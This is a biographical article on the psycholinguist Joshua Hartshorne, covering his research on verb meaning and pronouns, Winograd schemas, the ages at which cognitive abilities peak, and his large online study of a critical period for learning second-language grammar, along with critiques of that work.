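# Joshua Hartshorne: career and research of a psycholinguist

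## Education and doctoral research at Harvard, to 2012

Joshua K. Hartshorne is an American psycholinguist who studies how the mind learns and understands language. He earned a degree in mathematics at Oberlin College in 2002 and a doctorate in psychology at Harvard in 2012. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2012 to 2015 and ran a laboratory at Boston College from 2016 to 2024. He then moved to the MGH Institute of Health Professions in Boston, where he is a research associate professor and directs the Advanced Analytics and Artificial Intelligence Group. Much of his work concerns how children are able to learn a language and why they end up better at it than people who start as adults.

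### The problem of getting started

In *About Joshua K. Hartshorne*, a research summary on his group's website, Hartshorne describes language acquisition as a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning words takes knowledge of the world, much of that knowledge comes through words, and infants start with no words. Someone who hears "Agnes ate the rambutan" can work out that a rambutan is a food, but only by knowing the word "ate" and knowing that people eat food. A definition doesn't solve the problem, since "a tropical fruit much like a lychee" is useless to anyone who has never heard of lychees or the tropics, and many people who know about the tropics do so because somebody told them.

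Children do get started, so something must break the circle. Of the possible explanations, Hartshorne is most interested in forms of bootstrapping, in which a child uses one kind of knowledge to start learning another. In semantic bootstrapping, she uses what she understands of an event to learn how her language builds sentences. If she expects the person who makes something move to be the subject, she can watch people push and throw things and notice how her language marks subjects, such as by word order in English, endings in Russian or particles in Japanese. In syntactic bootstrapping, she uses syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences, to learn what words mean. Hartshorne, O'Donnell and colleagues (2016), in *Psych verbs, the linking problem, and the acquisition of language*, give the example of a child who hears "The boy gorped the dog". She doesn't know what gorping is, but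 she can tell that the boy did it to the dog.

A critical period is a span of life in which people learn something better than they can later, whatever the cause. Hartshorne has studied this in language, where adults have trouble learning new ones. Large language models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. They first appear in his work in the 2020s, when he and others asked what it would take for such a system to understand anything.

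### Before Harvard

Neurotree's *Joshua K. Hartshorne*, an entry in a user-edited family tree of academics, lists him in John Monahan's laboratory at Central Michigan University in 1997. Hartshorne's curriculum vitae includes an April 1998 conference paper with Monahan on how fast people spot an item that stands out in a display. Months later he started at Oberlin, where he studied mathematics and won a college essay prize in philosophy. From 2000 he worked for Michael Ullman, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University. In 2006 and 2007 he worked for Yuhong Jiang at Harvard, and the two studied how people learn to see separate things as a group.

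The work with Ullman led to his first journal article, in 2006, on why girls say "holded" more than boys do. Small children often say "holded" or "mouses", forms they have probably never heard from an adult. Psychologists call these errors over-regularizations, and argued about their cause through the 1980s and 1990s. One camp thought that the child applies a rule, "add -ed", whenever the memorized form "held" fails to come to mind. The other thought that the child copies the pattern of similar words in memory.

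Ullman belonged to the first camp. On his theory, words are stored in declarative memory, which also holds facts and word lists, while the rules of grammar depend on procedural memory. Women tend to do better than men on tests of verbal memory. In *Why girls say "holded" but boys say "held"* (2007), a post on his Field of Science blog, Hartshorne recalled reasoning that girls should therefore remember "held" better and make fewer of these errors. To check, he and Ullman went through more than 100,000 utterances from CHILDES, a database of transcripts of children's speech, according to *Eated Their Own Words* (2006), a blog post about the study. The girls over-regularized about three times as often as the boys.

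That was the reverse of the prediction, and Hartshorne and Ullman then looked at which verbs the children got wrong. Medical Xpress' *Study of language use in children suggests sex influences how brain processes* (2006), a reprint of Georgetown's press release, gives their explanation. The girls' errors clustered on verbs that rhyme with many regular ones. For example, "holded" rhymes with "folded" and "molded", and "blowed" with "flowed" and "rowed". The boys' errors showed no such pattern. They concluded that the girls had memorized many regular past tenses along with the irregular ones and were extending the pattern by analogy, while the boys were applying the rule. Hartshorne admitted a year later that it was still not well understood why analogy should produce more errors than a rule.

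The sample was small. Kidd and Lum (2008), in *Sex differences in past tense overregularization*, give it as fifteen boys and ten girls (the press release reverses the numbers), and in a group of ten girls, a few who make the error constantly can raise the average considerably. Kidd and Lum found no difference between the sexes in an experiment with eighty children, so the difference in error rates looks doubtful. *Children's Computation of Complex Linguistic Forms*, a later study from Ullman's group, gives some support to the memory explanation, which the same group had proposed. In that study, girls seemed to store regular past tenses and boys to assemble them.

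### Al, Bart and the dax

Hartshorne entered Harvard's doctoral programme in 2007, according to Neurotree, and his curriculum vitae lists a small Harvard grant from the same year, which is consistent with that date. His adviser was Jesse Snedeker, a Harvard psychologist who studies language, as both his curriculum vitae and his former faculty page at Boston College confirm. He later studied critical periods with Steven Pinker, another Harvard psychologist, who was a co-author and not his adviser. Hartshorne and Snedeker have continued to collaborate for many years since his degree, and they later proposed Conceptual Nativism, a theory that language originates in the structure of human thought.

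His dissertation was about pronouns in sentences that explain something. Readers take "he" to be Al in "Al frightened Bart because he is scary", but Bart in "Al frightened Bart because he is timid". The grammar is the same in both. Readers know that scary people cause fright and that timid people frighten easily, so they pick the man for whom the explanation makes sense. With "feared", the choices are reversed. "He" is Bart in "Al feared Bart because he is scary" and Al in "Al feared Bart because he is timid".

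Implicit causality is the tendency of a verb to suggest which of two people caused an event. In "Al frightened Bart because he is a dax", the made-up word "dax" gives no clue to who "he" is, yet people tend to choose Al. If the verb is "feared", they tend to choose Bart. An informative word like "timid" in place of "dax" can override this tendency.

Where does the lean come from? Many psychologists thought it came from world knowledge. On their account the verb itself has nothing in it about causes; readers have simply learned who tends to bring about frights, or criticism, or praise. Part of the evidence was that social roles matter. People are more ready to hold the traitor responsible in "The monarch criticized the traitor" than to hold the monarch responsible in "The traitor criticized the monarch". This was the account that Hartshorne and Snedeker set out to test. Their alternative was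 that the cause is part of what the verb means. "Frighten" means something like "cause to be afraid", so anyone who knows the word already knows that its subject is the cause. (There was also a null hypothesis, that each verb carries an arbitrary mark which speakers have to memorize, much as nouns in many languages have a gender.)

If a verb's meaning determines how people interpret a pronoun that follows it, verbs with the same kind of meaning should bias people toward the same interpretation. Hartshorne and Snedeker (2012) tested this on a much larger scale than anyone before them in *Verb argument structure predicts implicit causality*, which came out online that August and in print in 2013. Earlier studies had reused a small set of verbs, many of them chosen because they showed a strong effect. Hartshorne and Snedeker put 720 common English verbs into the frame "Sally VERBs Mary because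 she is a dax" and asked 1,365 online volunteers who the dax was. Each volunteer judged 25 verbs, so about 47 people judged each verb.

Most of the verbs, 418 of 720, had no statistically clear bias, while 265 pointed to the object and 37 to the subject. The two researchers then took the 328 verbs with a single meaning and sorted them by VerbNet, a database that groups verbs mainly by the sentences they can appear in. "Like" and "please" fall into different classes, for example, because "I liked that he was so honest" is good English and "I pleased that he was so honest" is not. The test was fair because the sorting doesn't depend on pronouns. VerbNet's classes matched the behaviour of 56% of the verbs, against 33% by chance. Four older schemes with only a few broad categories matched between 28% and 31%, against about 25% by chance.

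That comparison slightly favors VerbNet. The 56% covers only the 135 verbs in classes with at least five members, and Hartshorne and Snedeker determined each class's direction from the same answers they then scored.

Their second experiment was stricter because they began with a prediction. They tested another 1,025 volunteers on every verb from a standard list of two classes, 220 like "frighten" and 44 like "fear". People chose the object 81.5% of the time after fear-type verbs and 35.7% of the time after frighten-type verbs. Measured against 58.4%, the average rate of object choices for single-meaning verbs in the first experiment, all 44 fear-type verbs leaned towards the object and 202 of the 220 frighten-type verbs leaned towards the subject. Measured against 50%, 184 frighten-type verbs leaned towards the subject. Among verbs with one meaning, the two classes did not overlap, except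 for "alienate".

This is strong evidence that a verb's class predicts how people read the pronoun, at least for verbs of emotion, but weaker evidence against the theory that readers rely on world knowledge. The title of Hartshorne's 2011 conference talk bluntly ended "Lexically-encoded meaning, not world knowledge", but in the article he and Snedeker granted that their opponents could amend the theory to fit the results. The concepts people use to sort events presumably shape both verb classes and what people know about frightening and fearing, so the two would match whichever one readers rely on. Hartshorne and Snedeker wrote that separating them would require teaching people new verbs while controlling what they know about the events. If the bias in how people read the pronoun follows automatically from the verb's meaning, it should appear immediately.

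### How children learn who goes where

"Frighten" and "fear" are also a problem for bootstrapping. Bart feels the fear in both "Al frightens Bart" and "Bart fears Al", but he is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second. If nothing in the meaning explains the difference, children cannot use the meaning of these verbs to predict their syntax, or their syntax to guess at their meaning. They would have to learn the arrangement verb by verb, and several linguists had concluded that they do. Hartshorne worked on the question with Snedeker as a graduate student, and they published a first report with three colleagues in 2010 and the full paper in *Cognition* in 2016. The competing explanation in this work was verb-by-verb learning rather than world knowledge.

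Hartshorne and colleagues proposed that fear-type verbs describe a lasting attitude towards somebody, while frighten-type verbs describe an episode that somebody or something caused. To test the difference in duration, they asked 48 adults how long the feeling in each of 258 sentences would last, on a seven-point scale from seconds to years. Fear-type verbs averaged 5.2, and most frighten-type verbs were nearer 3. To test the difference in cause, they asked twenty people to act as jurors in a science-fiction world where it is a crime to cause emotions in others. For 214 of the 216 frighten-type verbs, the jurors most often convicted the subject, such as Mary in "Mary frightened Sally". For 40 of the 42 fear-type verbs, they reached no clear verdict. Speakers of Mandarin and Korean divided the verbs of their own languages in much the same way.

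The split judgments are hard to reconcile with the pronoun study. If "fear" specifies no cause, readers should be unsure whether "he" means Al or Bart in "Al feared Bart because he is a dax". They aren't, and the fear-type verbs were the more uniform of the two classes. Drawing on VerbNet, Hartshorne and Snedeker answered that the person who fears is reacting to the object, and that being what somebody reacts to is close to being a cause. That may be right, but it means the theory needs a looser claim than that the verb specifies who the cause is.

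The team tested whether children use the distinction when learning verbs. They taught invented verbs such as "wixter" and "gorfin" to 62 children between four and seven. About half the children learned verbs for attitudes, such as envying somebody, and the rest learned verbs for episodes, such as disgust at something slimy. The explanations did not indicate who would be the subject. Each child then heard stories about animals and answered questions like "Who did Bear wixter?" The answers showed whether the child took Bear to be having the feeling or causing it. The four- and five-year-olds treated the verb like "frighten" 66% of the time if it described an episode and 33% if it described an attitude. For the six- and seven-year-olds, the figures were 69% and 27%.

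Adults did something similar with invented verbs in English, Japanese and Russian, although the Russian result was not reliable across the individual verbs. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that children learn each emotion verb separately. It is less clear how much of the pattern the children knew before learning any emotion verbs. Each child answered only two test questions, and in earlier work by the same group four-year-olds already understood "scare", "surprise" and "frighten", so the children could have learned part of the pattern from those verbs.

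### Replication

Both verb projects covered nearly every English verb of the relevant kind, partly because results from a few favourite examples may not hold for the rest. By 2012 Hartshorne was also asking how many published results hold up. In *Tracking Replicability as a Method of Post-Publication Open Evaluation* (2012), he and Adena Schachner, of the same Harvard department, proposed a public record of which findings replicate, meaning that other researchers get the same result when they repeat the study.

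Hartshorne and Schachner argued that scientists earn their standing by how much they publish and how often others cite them, and journals earn theirs by citations, whether or not the findings are true. They pointed out that false or controversial findings often attract many citations. They supported better statistical methods but doubted that such reforms would succeed while the incentives stayed the same. They proposed an open online system to collect reports of replications, check their quality and give researchers a reason to contribute. EASE's *Tracking replications as method of post-publication evaluation* (2012) summarized the proposal for science editors. Hartmann, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) have since returned to the same problem in *Tracking and mainstreaming replications in the social, cognitive, and behavioral sciences*, with a working online database of this kind.

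In May 2012 Hartshorne and Schachner also wrote a short piece, "Where's the data?", for a special section of the British magazine *The Psychologist*. *Replication, replication, replication* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) introduced the section. In the same year Hartshorne contributed to the first of several papers by the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers who set out to estimate how reproducible psychological findings are. His list of *Publications* includes the group's papers of 2012 and 2014, its 2015 report in *Science*, and a 2016 reply in the same journal to a comment on that report.

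## Postdoctoral research at MIT, 2012 to 2015

In his curriculum vitae, Hartshorne (2024) lists two posts at MIT, both under the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. From 2012 to 2015 he held a Ruth L. Kirschstein fellowship, a federal award for researchers in training, and later in 2015 he was a postdoctoral associate. He worked with Tenenbaum on how people use common sense to understand pronouns. He and Laura Germine, a psychologist he knew from Harvard, also finished a study of the ages at which mental abilities peak.

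*Josh Tenenbaum*, a profile from the German research centre Science of Intelligence, describes Tenenbaum as best known for theories that treat thinking as probabilistic inference in generative models. A generative model describes how the world produces what people see, for instance that stronger people usually win at tug-of-war. Someone with this model can predict who will win, or work backwards from the result to infer who was probably stronger. On this view, understanding a sentence means working backwards from the words to what the speaker probably had in mind.

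### Agnes, Bea and the rope

One of Hartshorne's examples is "Agnes beat Bea in tug-of-war although she is strong". Most people take "she" to mean Bea, though the grammar doesn't determine this.

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener who knows nothing about the two women gives each a 50% chance of winning, and that being strong raises a person's chance to 75%. If "she" is Agnes, her strength raises Agnes's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. If "she" is Bea, Bea's strength lowers Agnes's chance to 25%. "Although" signals that the second half of the sentence should have made the first half less likely. Only Bea's strength does that, so "she" is probably Bea. If the speaker says "weak" instead of "strong", "she" is probably Agnes by the same reasoning.

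This calculation needs only the meaning of "although" and some knowledge of tug-of-war, with nothing specific to pronouns. But a listener could get the same answers from a memorized rule about strength and winning, without modelling anything. Hartshorne, Jennings and colleagues later tried to separate these possibilities in *When circumstances change, update your pronouns* (2019), which tested a model that Hartshorne, Tobias Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum had proposed in 2014. They gave people scenarios that reversed the usual link between strength and winning. Someone following a fixed rule would keep giving the old answers, while someone reasoning from a model would change them. People's judgments agreed well with the model's predictions. The team published this as a one-paragraph abstract without figures, so it is hard to judge how much better the model did than its rivals.

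At Harvard, Hartshorne and Snedeker had argued that implicit causality comes from the meaning of the verb and not from world knowledge. The later position looks like a change of mind, but the two are compatible if listeners use the verb to make a first guess and the rest of the sentence to revise it. "Dax" gives them no information for revising the guess, so they keep it.

He also continued the work on verbs. In *The causes and consequences explicit in verbs* (2015), Hartshorne, Timothy O'Donnell and Tenenbaum asked whether a verb also suggests who will feel the consequences of an event. After reading "Because Al frightened Bart, he", people expect a consequence and tend to take "he" to mean Bart. When they expect a cause instead, they tend to choose Al. A verb's class predicted people's choices in both kinds of sentence, which the three took as further evidence that verbs carry this information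 in their meaning.

### Winograd schemas

*Language & Common Sense* (Hartshorne & Tenenbaum, 2015) announced a workshop at that year's meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. Hartshorne and Tenenbaum wrote that the software behind internet search, machine translation and dictation was impressive but did not really understand language, and suggested that it lacked common sense. Speakers leave out a great deal because listeners can fill it in. For example, listeners can infer that "the elephant on the wall" is probably a picture and "the elephant on the truck" is probably an animal.

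The workshop had a special session on Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes who a pronoun refers to. In the original pair, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd in 1972, a city council denies protesters a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". Readers take "they" to be the council in the first sentence and the protesters in the second, because they know what councils and protesters are like. Hector Levesque and two colleagues had proposed such puzzles as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

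Hartshorne shared the session with a linguist, Andrew Kehler, and a computer scientist, Charles Ortiz. *Publications* lists his talk as "Achieving human-level performance on (some) Winograd Schema via a model of common sense". The "(some)" is an important qualification, because a model of tug-of-war contains nothing about permits, and somebody has to supply the knowledge for each new kind of situation. The title was still ambitious for 2015. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original 285 examples appeared in 2018 and scored 57.1%.

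*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that AI systems passed 90% by 2019. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) describes even a later collection of 44,000 such puzzles as less challenging for large language models than expected. The systems that passed 90% learned from text and had no built-in model of city councils. That counts against the workshop's suggestion that machines may need explicit representations of world knowledge, at least for puzzles of this kind. It doesn't show whether the systems could cope with a world where the weak win at tug-of-war. Hartshorne later returned to language models and pronouns.

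### Two odd results

The study with Germine began while both were graduate students at Harvard. Psychologists had long distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to think quickly and recall information, from crystallized intelligence, or accumulated knowledge. The usual view was that fluid intelligence peaks at about 20 and then declines, while crystallized intelligence peaks in middle age.

MIT News' *The rise and fall of cognitive skills* describes two results that did not fit expectations. In 2011 Germine published a study in which face recognition improved until people's early thirties. Around the same time, Hartshorne found that performance on a visual short-term memory test peaked at about the same age. Both had collected their data on the internet, and according to Harvard Gazette's *Smarter by the minute, sort of*, they worried that they had only found a quirk of the internet users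 who were around thirty.

To check, Hartshorne and Germine turned to old results from the Wechsler intelligence and memory scales, standard paper tests with about thirty parts between them, such as memorizing digits and assembling puzzles. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Cognitive Upside of Aging* describes the data as scores from 2,450 people, tested in the 1990s and sorted into 13 age groups from 16 to 89. Hartshorne and Germine developed a way to compare the age of peak performance across the parts, and found that it varied. According to the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, processing speed and memory for stories peaked around the end of high school, some visual and abstract reasoning levelled off in early adulthood and fell from the thirties, and vocabulary and general information peaked in the forties or later.

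This made it unlikely that the findings were peculiar to internet users. But the 13 groups, with 2,450 people in total, averaged fewer than 200 people each, too few to place a peak precisely.

### Nearly 50,000 volunteers

They went back to the web for more data. Hartshorne ran gameswithwords.org, a site for experiments on language. Germine and the Harvard psychologist Ken Nakayama had founded testmybrain.org, which has offered short cognitive tests since 2008. By 2015 the two sites had collected data from nearly 3 million people. A study run as a public online quiz for thousands of volunteers or more is called a massive online experiment.

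The main reason for testing online was to reach ordinary adults. People with jobs and children rarely have a free afternoon to visit a laboratory, so psychologists mostly tested students and pensioners and knew much less about the ages in between. An online test takes a few minutes on any computer. Germine told the Harvard Gazette that the key was to make the tests engaging enough for people to try a second one or tell their friends. Large samples also let researchers follow performance almost year by year instead of comparing "young" with "old". During these years Hartshorne began a grammar quiz on the same principle, which later supplied the data for his critical period study.

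Hartshorne and Germine published the results in *Psychological Science* as *When does cognitive functioning peak?* (2015). They tested 48,537 participants online. They chose four tasks whose Wechsler counterparts had peaked at different ages and added a test of reading emotions, which the Wechsler scales lack. *Different mental abilities peak at different times of life* (Jarrett, 2015) describes several of the tasks and gives separate peak ages for the two memory tests.

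| Ability | Task | Age of best performance |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | Match symbols to digits quickly, using a key | 18 or 19 |
| Visual working memory | See four odd shapes, then judge whether a fifth matches one of them | About 25 |
| Working memory for numbers | Remember a string of digits | Early to mid-thirties |
| Reading emotions | Name a person's mood from a photograph of the eyes | Forties and fifties |
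| Vocabulary | Choose the word with the same meaning | Late sixties or early seventies |

Short-term memory as a whole improved until about 25, levelled off, and began to decline at about 35. The two researchers repeated the memory tests with more than 18,000 other volunteers, aged 10 to 73, and found the same pattern. Oddly, visual memory peaked at 25 here, rather than in the early thirties as in the result that had prompted Hartshorne's research.

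Hartshorne told MIT News that he and Germine had taken the existing theories and "showed that they're all wrong". That was an overstatement, since speed still peaked early and vocabulary late, as in the old account. But the old account did not allow for the results in the middle of the table, especially the long plateau in reading emotions between the ages of about 40 and 60. The study was among the five most viewed articles in *Psychological Science* that year.

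### Ageing or generations?

Each volunteer took a test at only one age, so the curve compares different people and doesn't follow anyone over time. The 70-year-olds went to school in a different era from the 20-year-olds, did different jobs and grew up on different food. If people born earlier had less schooling, they may score lower for that reason, and the curve will show a decline that no individual went through. Volunteering can distort the curve in the opposite direction, because the 70-year-olds who take quizzes online may be sharper than others their age.

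The statistician Andrew Gelman raised the first problem on his blog (Gelman, 2015). He found the paper interesting and its approach reasonable, but thought Hartshorne and Germine had discussed the confusion of age with generation without resolving it. He also saw no peak in the vocabulary curve, which kept rising. Germine replied that the data were public and that the study's vocabulary results broadly matched those of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that includes a vocabulary test. She agreed that it was an open question how representative the older volunteers were.

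For speed and memory, the two could better test whether the peaks reflected age or generation, because the Wechsler scores were about twenty years older than the online ones. If a peak at 30 belonged to a generation, it should have moved to about 50 by the time of the online study. Instead, the peak ages in both sets of scores broadly agreed. There is no such check for reading emotions.

Vocabulary, however, had peaked in the forties in the Wechsler data, about two decades earlier than online, so Hartshorne and Germine split the General Social Survey by period. According to the Harvard Gazette, vocabulary peaked in the early forties in the surveys of 1974 to 1987, at around 50 in those of 1988 to 1997, and at 65 in those of 1998 to 2012. Germine attributed the shift to better education and more office work. But subtracting each age from the middle of its period gives birth years of about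 1938, 1942 and 1940, so the best scores seem to have come from roughly the same generation each time. The late peak in vocabulary may therefore be due more to the particular generation born around 1940 than to a general tendency for vocabulary to peak at 68.

One commenter on Gelman's post raised another problem, which a larger sample would not fix. If one person's ability rises throughout life and another's falls throughout, their average can still peak in the middle. Only repeated tests of the same people can rule this out.

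### Later tests

In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) analysed scores on a newer edition of the Wechsler scales for 1,660 Americans aged 20 to 90. They weighted the age groups to have the same mix of education, which removes one large difference between generations. Processing speed and reasoning were best at 20 to 24, the youngest group, and working memory at 25 to 29. Verbal skills were best at 45 to 54 and then stayed fairly stable into the early seventies. The abilities peaked in the same order as in 2015, but the verbal peak came about two decades earlier than the vocabulary peak in the online data, which is another reason to distrust the later figure.

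Novotný, Klil-Drori and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, avoided comparing generations by testing the same people twice, about eight years apart. They pooled data from 14,389 adults in China, the United States and the Czech Republic. Attention, language and other skills apart from memory began to decline in the early thirties, and memory only after 50. Overall performance among people in their thirties fell by only 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, and some people improved. This is the best support so far for the claim that abilities decline at different times. It can't confirm the ages in the table, because the tests were different and about four-fifths of the participants came from a Chinese sample with an average age of 57.

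The age at which working memory peaks is the least settled. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits*, which used repeated tests, put the peak at 34, close to the 2015 figure for working memory for numbers. *Cognition across the Lifespan* put it at about 20, in a sample of 45,779.

Other researchers have gone back to looking for a single peak. Petrova (2026), in *When do humans reach their psychological peak?*, describes an index by Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski that combines intelligence with personality, financial literacy and other traits. The index is highest between 55 and 60, but that age depends on how much weight each trait gets, and most of the data again compare people of different ages at one time. In the same review, the ability to read faces held fairly steady through midlife and fell after 65, much as Hartshorne and Germine had found.

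In 2024 Hartshorne presented a much larger comparison in a poster, *Robust heterogeneity in cognitive development*, which covered 37 sets of online test results, the smallest with 4,201 people and the largest with 929,078. He estimated the ages at which performance on each test rose or fell, then grouped tests with similar patterns. He concluded that the split between fluid and crystallized intelligence is too coarse, but left open whether speed and experience, combined in different proportions, could still produce all the curves. Gelman had similarly wondered in 2015 whether many of the curves were the sum of a rising line for experience and a falling one for performance.

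With Germine and Christopher Erb, Hartshorne also studied cognitive control, the ability to ignore a distraction or hold back a habitual response. In their 2022 and 2023 papers, they reported that tests psychologists often treat as measures of this one ability show different patterns of change with age. In 2024, he, Germine and three others urged developmental psychologists to adopt citizen science, in which members of the public volunteer for research or help carry it out.

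## Boston College and the critical period study, 2016 to 2024

Hartshorne moved to Boston College in 2016 as an assistant professor of psychology and set up the Language Learning Laboratory. Its best-known work estimates how long people keep a child's ability to learn grammar. He had begun collecting the data at MIT, and he published the result with Tenenbaum and Pinker in *Cognition* in 2018 as *A critical period for second language acquisition*. They concluded that the ability holds steady until age 17.4 and then declines. Every specific theory they knew of had put the decline in childhood.

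### Why final proficiency is a poor guide

Adults learn a new language faster than children in laboratory comparisons and in the first months of an immersion course, perhaps because they use deliberate strategies and draw on their first language. Children end up better at the language than adults, but only after years.

For that reason, most researchers had compared ultimate attainment, meaning how proficient people finally become, with the age at which they started. But the theories are about learning ability, or how fast a person of a given age can learn. Researchers can't observe that ability directly or infer it from ultimate attainment.

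In simulations, Hartshorne and colleagues showed that a steady decline in learning ability from infancy and a sudden drop in late adolescence can produce final proficiency scores that look the same. For example, if learning ability collapsed at 15 and mastering a language took ten years, a child who started at 5 would get all ten years at full speed, but one who started at 6 would get only nine. Final proficiency would fall with each later starting age after 5, even though ability stayed the same until 15. A researcher with only the final scores could easily conclude that the ability starts to fade at 5, ten years too early.

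Working out the ability curve therefore requires data from people of many ages who started learning at many ages, including some who are still learning. It also requires a sensitive test, because even noticeable errors can be rare. Errors like "runned" are among the first things adults notice about preschoolers' speech, yet they occur in only 0.75% of preschoolers' utterances. Tenenbaum said in MIT's announcement of the study that it had previously been very difficult to get all the data the question required.

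### A quiz that guessed people's native language

The team calculated that they needed several hundred thousand people, far more than a university could test in a laboratory. Partly inspired by a dialect quiz in the *New York Times*, Hartshorne built a grammar quiz that took under ten minutes and ended with a computer's three best guesses at the player's native language and dialect of English. People enjoyed the guesses and shared the quiz more than 300,000 times on Facebook.

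Players judged whether sentences such as "Who whom kissed?" were grammatical and matched sentences to pictures. The grammar score used only the 95 of 132 items on which at least 70% of adult native speakers agreed in each of thirteen dialects, including Irish, Indian and Singaporean English. Most of the other items were included to help the computer distinguish dialects.

After seeing the guesses, players could say how old they were when they began English and where they had lived. The team removed implausible answers, such as a starting age above the person's current age, which left 669,498 people. They then compared three groups:

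- Monolinguals grew up speaking only English.
- Immersion learners grew up with English and another language, or had spent at least 90% of their lives since first exposure to English in an English-speaking country.
- Non-immersion learners had spent at most 10% of that time in an English-speaking country, and no more than a year in total.

The main analysis covered 244,840 monolinguals, 44,412 immersion learners and 257,998 non-immersion learners. The team excluded people whose histories fell between these groups. The total of about 547,000 people is smaller than the headline figure but still very large for this field.

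### The model

Even with this many people there is a catch. A person's current age is always the starting age plus the years since, so no sample can separate the three without some assumption about how learning adds up over time. The team's assumption is the Exponential Learning with Sigmoidal Decay model, or ELSD. Its first equation gives a person's knowledge of grammar:

g(t) = 1 − exp(−∫ E · r(s) ds), adding up over every age s from te to t

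The second gives the learning rate, which is constant at first and may then fall:

r(t) = r0, up to age tc

r(t) = r0 · [1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α(t − tc − δ)))], after age tc

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g(t) | The share of the grammar a person knows at age t, from 0 to 1 |
| t | Current age |
| te | Age at which the person started English |
| r(t) | Learning rate at age t, which stands for learning ability |
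| E | A discount for people who get less English than monolinguals do |
| r0 | The learning rate before any decline |
| tc | The age at which the rate begins to fall |
| α | How steep the fall is |
| δ | How far the fall shifts earlier or later |

The integral adds up all the learning since the person started. Because of the exponential, someone learning at a constant rate picks up the same fraction of the remaining grammar each year, so progress slows as less remains. If E were 1 and r stayed at 0.1, for example, a person would know 63% of the grammar after ten years and 86% after twenty. After tc, the expression in square brackets shrinks towards zero. If δ is zero, the rate halves as soon as the person passes tc and then keeps falling, while a large δ delays most of the decline.

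To estimate these quantities, the team plotted average scores against current age, with separate curves for each group and starting age. A computer then tried many combinations of values and kept the one whose predicted curves came closest to the real ones. All the groups shared one learning-rate curve, but each could have its own E. In the best version, tc was 17.4, and the model accounted for 89% of the variation in data held back from the fitting. A version with a constant rate accounted for 66%, and one in which the rate dropped once and then stayed level accounted for 70%.

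Part of the evidence is visible without the model. If the ability to learn a language holds steady through childhood, children who start at 2 and at 8 should make about the same progress per year of practice. The learning curves for immersion learners who started before age 10 almost coincide.

Most monolinguals missed fewer than three of the 95 items, so the result might have depended on small differences near the top of the scale. To check, the team split the items into 47 that the youngest native speakers had already mastered and 48 that they hadn't. The two sets gave similar estimates, 17.3 and 18.2, which is reassuring. Another problem, shared with the Germine study, is that each volunteer took the quiz at only one age. People who began English at 10 in the 1970s probably encountered much less of it than those who began at 10 in the 2000s, and the model has no term for that difference.

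If the estimate is right, it counts against many explanations of the critical period. Puberty and the loss of brain connections in early childhood both come too early to explain the decline. Girls also showed no earlier decline than boys, although they reach puberty first. The explanations that remained for Hartshorne and colleagues were a change in the brain in late adolescence, a sudden onset of interference from the first language, or social changes at 17 or 18, when many people leave school and have less time or reason to study a language.

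### "Start before 10"

The study found that language learning slows down at age 17.4, and that people need to start by about 10 to have enough years of learning at full speed. Some newspapers reported the study as advice to start before the age of 10. *Your window to learn new languages may still be open*, in Science News Explores, explained the difference between the two ages to young readers.

Native speakers in the sample kept improving until about age 30, though most of the gains came in the first ten to twenty years. The team therefore measured ultimate attainment only in people with at least 30 years of experience. Among 11,371 immersion learners, final scores hardly depended on starting age up to 12 and fell steeply after that. Among 29,708 non-immersion learners, the decline began at 9. A second method, which compared whole learning curves, gave similar ages, and the team put the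 start of the decline at 10 to 12.

Even people who had grown up with English and another language scored slightly lower than monolinguals. In the study's model, the difference arose because they heard only 63% as much English. Li and Hartshorne returned to the gap in a 2022 paper, "Even simultaneous bilinguals do not reach monolingual levels of proficiency in syntax".

Lab Manager's *Brain's Window for Language Learning Open until Adulthood* reported that the ability to learn languages lasts a decade longer than scientists had thought. This compared how long the ability lasts with earlier findings about ultimate attainment, the level learners eventually reach. The best-known earlier study, by Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport in 1989, had found that immigrants who began English by age 7 reached the level of native speakers and those who began at 8 to 10 did not. For ultimate attainment,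 the new cut-off was only a few years later.

The new finding may not conflict with Johnson and Newport's, which came from a study of 69 participants. When Hartshorne and colleagues drew thousands of random samples of that size from their own data, the apparent cut-off could fall at almost any age. They concluded that a study of this kind needs more than 10,000 participants. Jan Vanhove had already argued on statistical grounds that it needs thousands.

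The finding also gives little support to language lessons in nursery school, since non-immersion learners who started at 4 ended up no better than those who started at 9. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, complained that people misread the advantage of young immigrants as a case for early foreign-language classes, even though the circumstances are wholly different.

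### The dispute

Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist, raised several objections to the study in a 2018 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The study gave no margin of error for its estimate of 17.4 years. It treated all questions as equally informative, although a wrong answer to an easy question is more likely to be accidental than a wrong answer to a hard one. Many people scored near the top, where the test may not detect further learning, and education or family income might distort the comparison between early and late starters. Frank also pointed out that the model assumes a finite amount of grammar. Some linguists think of grammar as a store of patterns that can keep growing, as vocabulary does.

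In a commentary, Arturo Hernandez and three colleagues accepted the late cut-off and asked what it might reflect. Hernandez and Bodet (2021) summarize the commentary in *What Does a Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition Mean?* They suggest that grammar learning rests on many other skills, and that the closing window belongs to this larger set. They favour a theory that brain regions become specialized partly in response to their neighbours, a process that may continue well past infancy. The idea still needs evidence, and they propose using brain imaging and studies of early brain injury to find out which skills are involved. They also describe the decline in ability as beginning at 10 to 12 and ending at 17, so newspapers were not alone in confusing the two ages.

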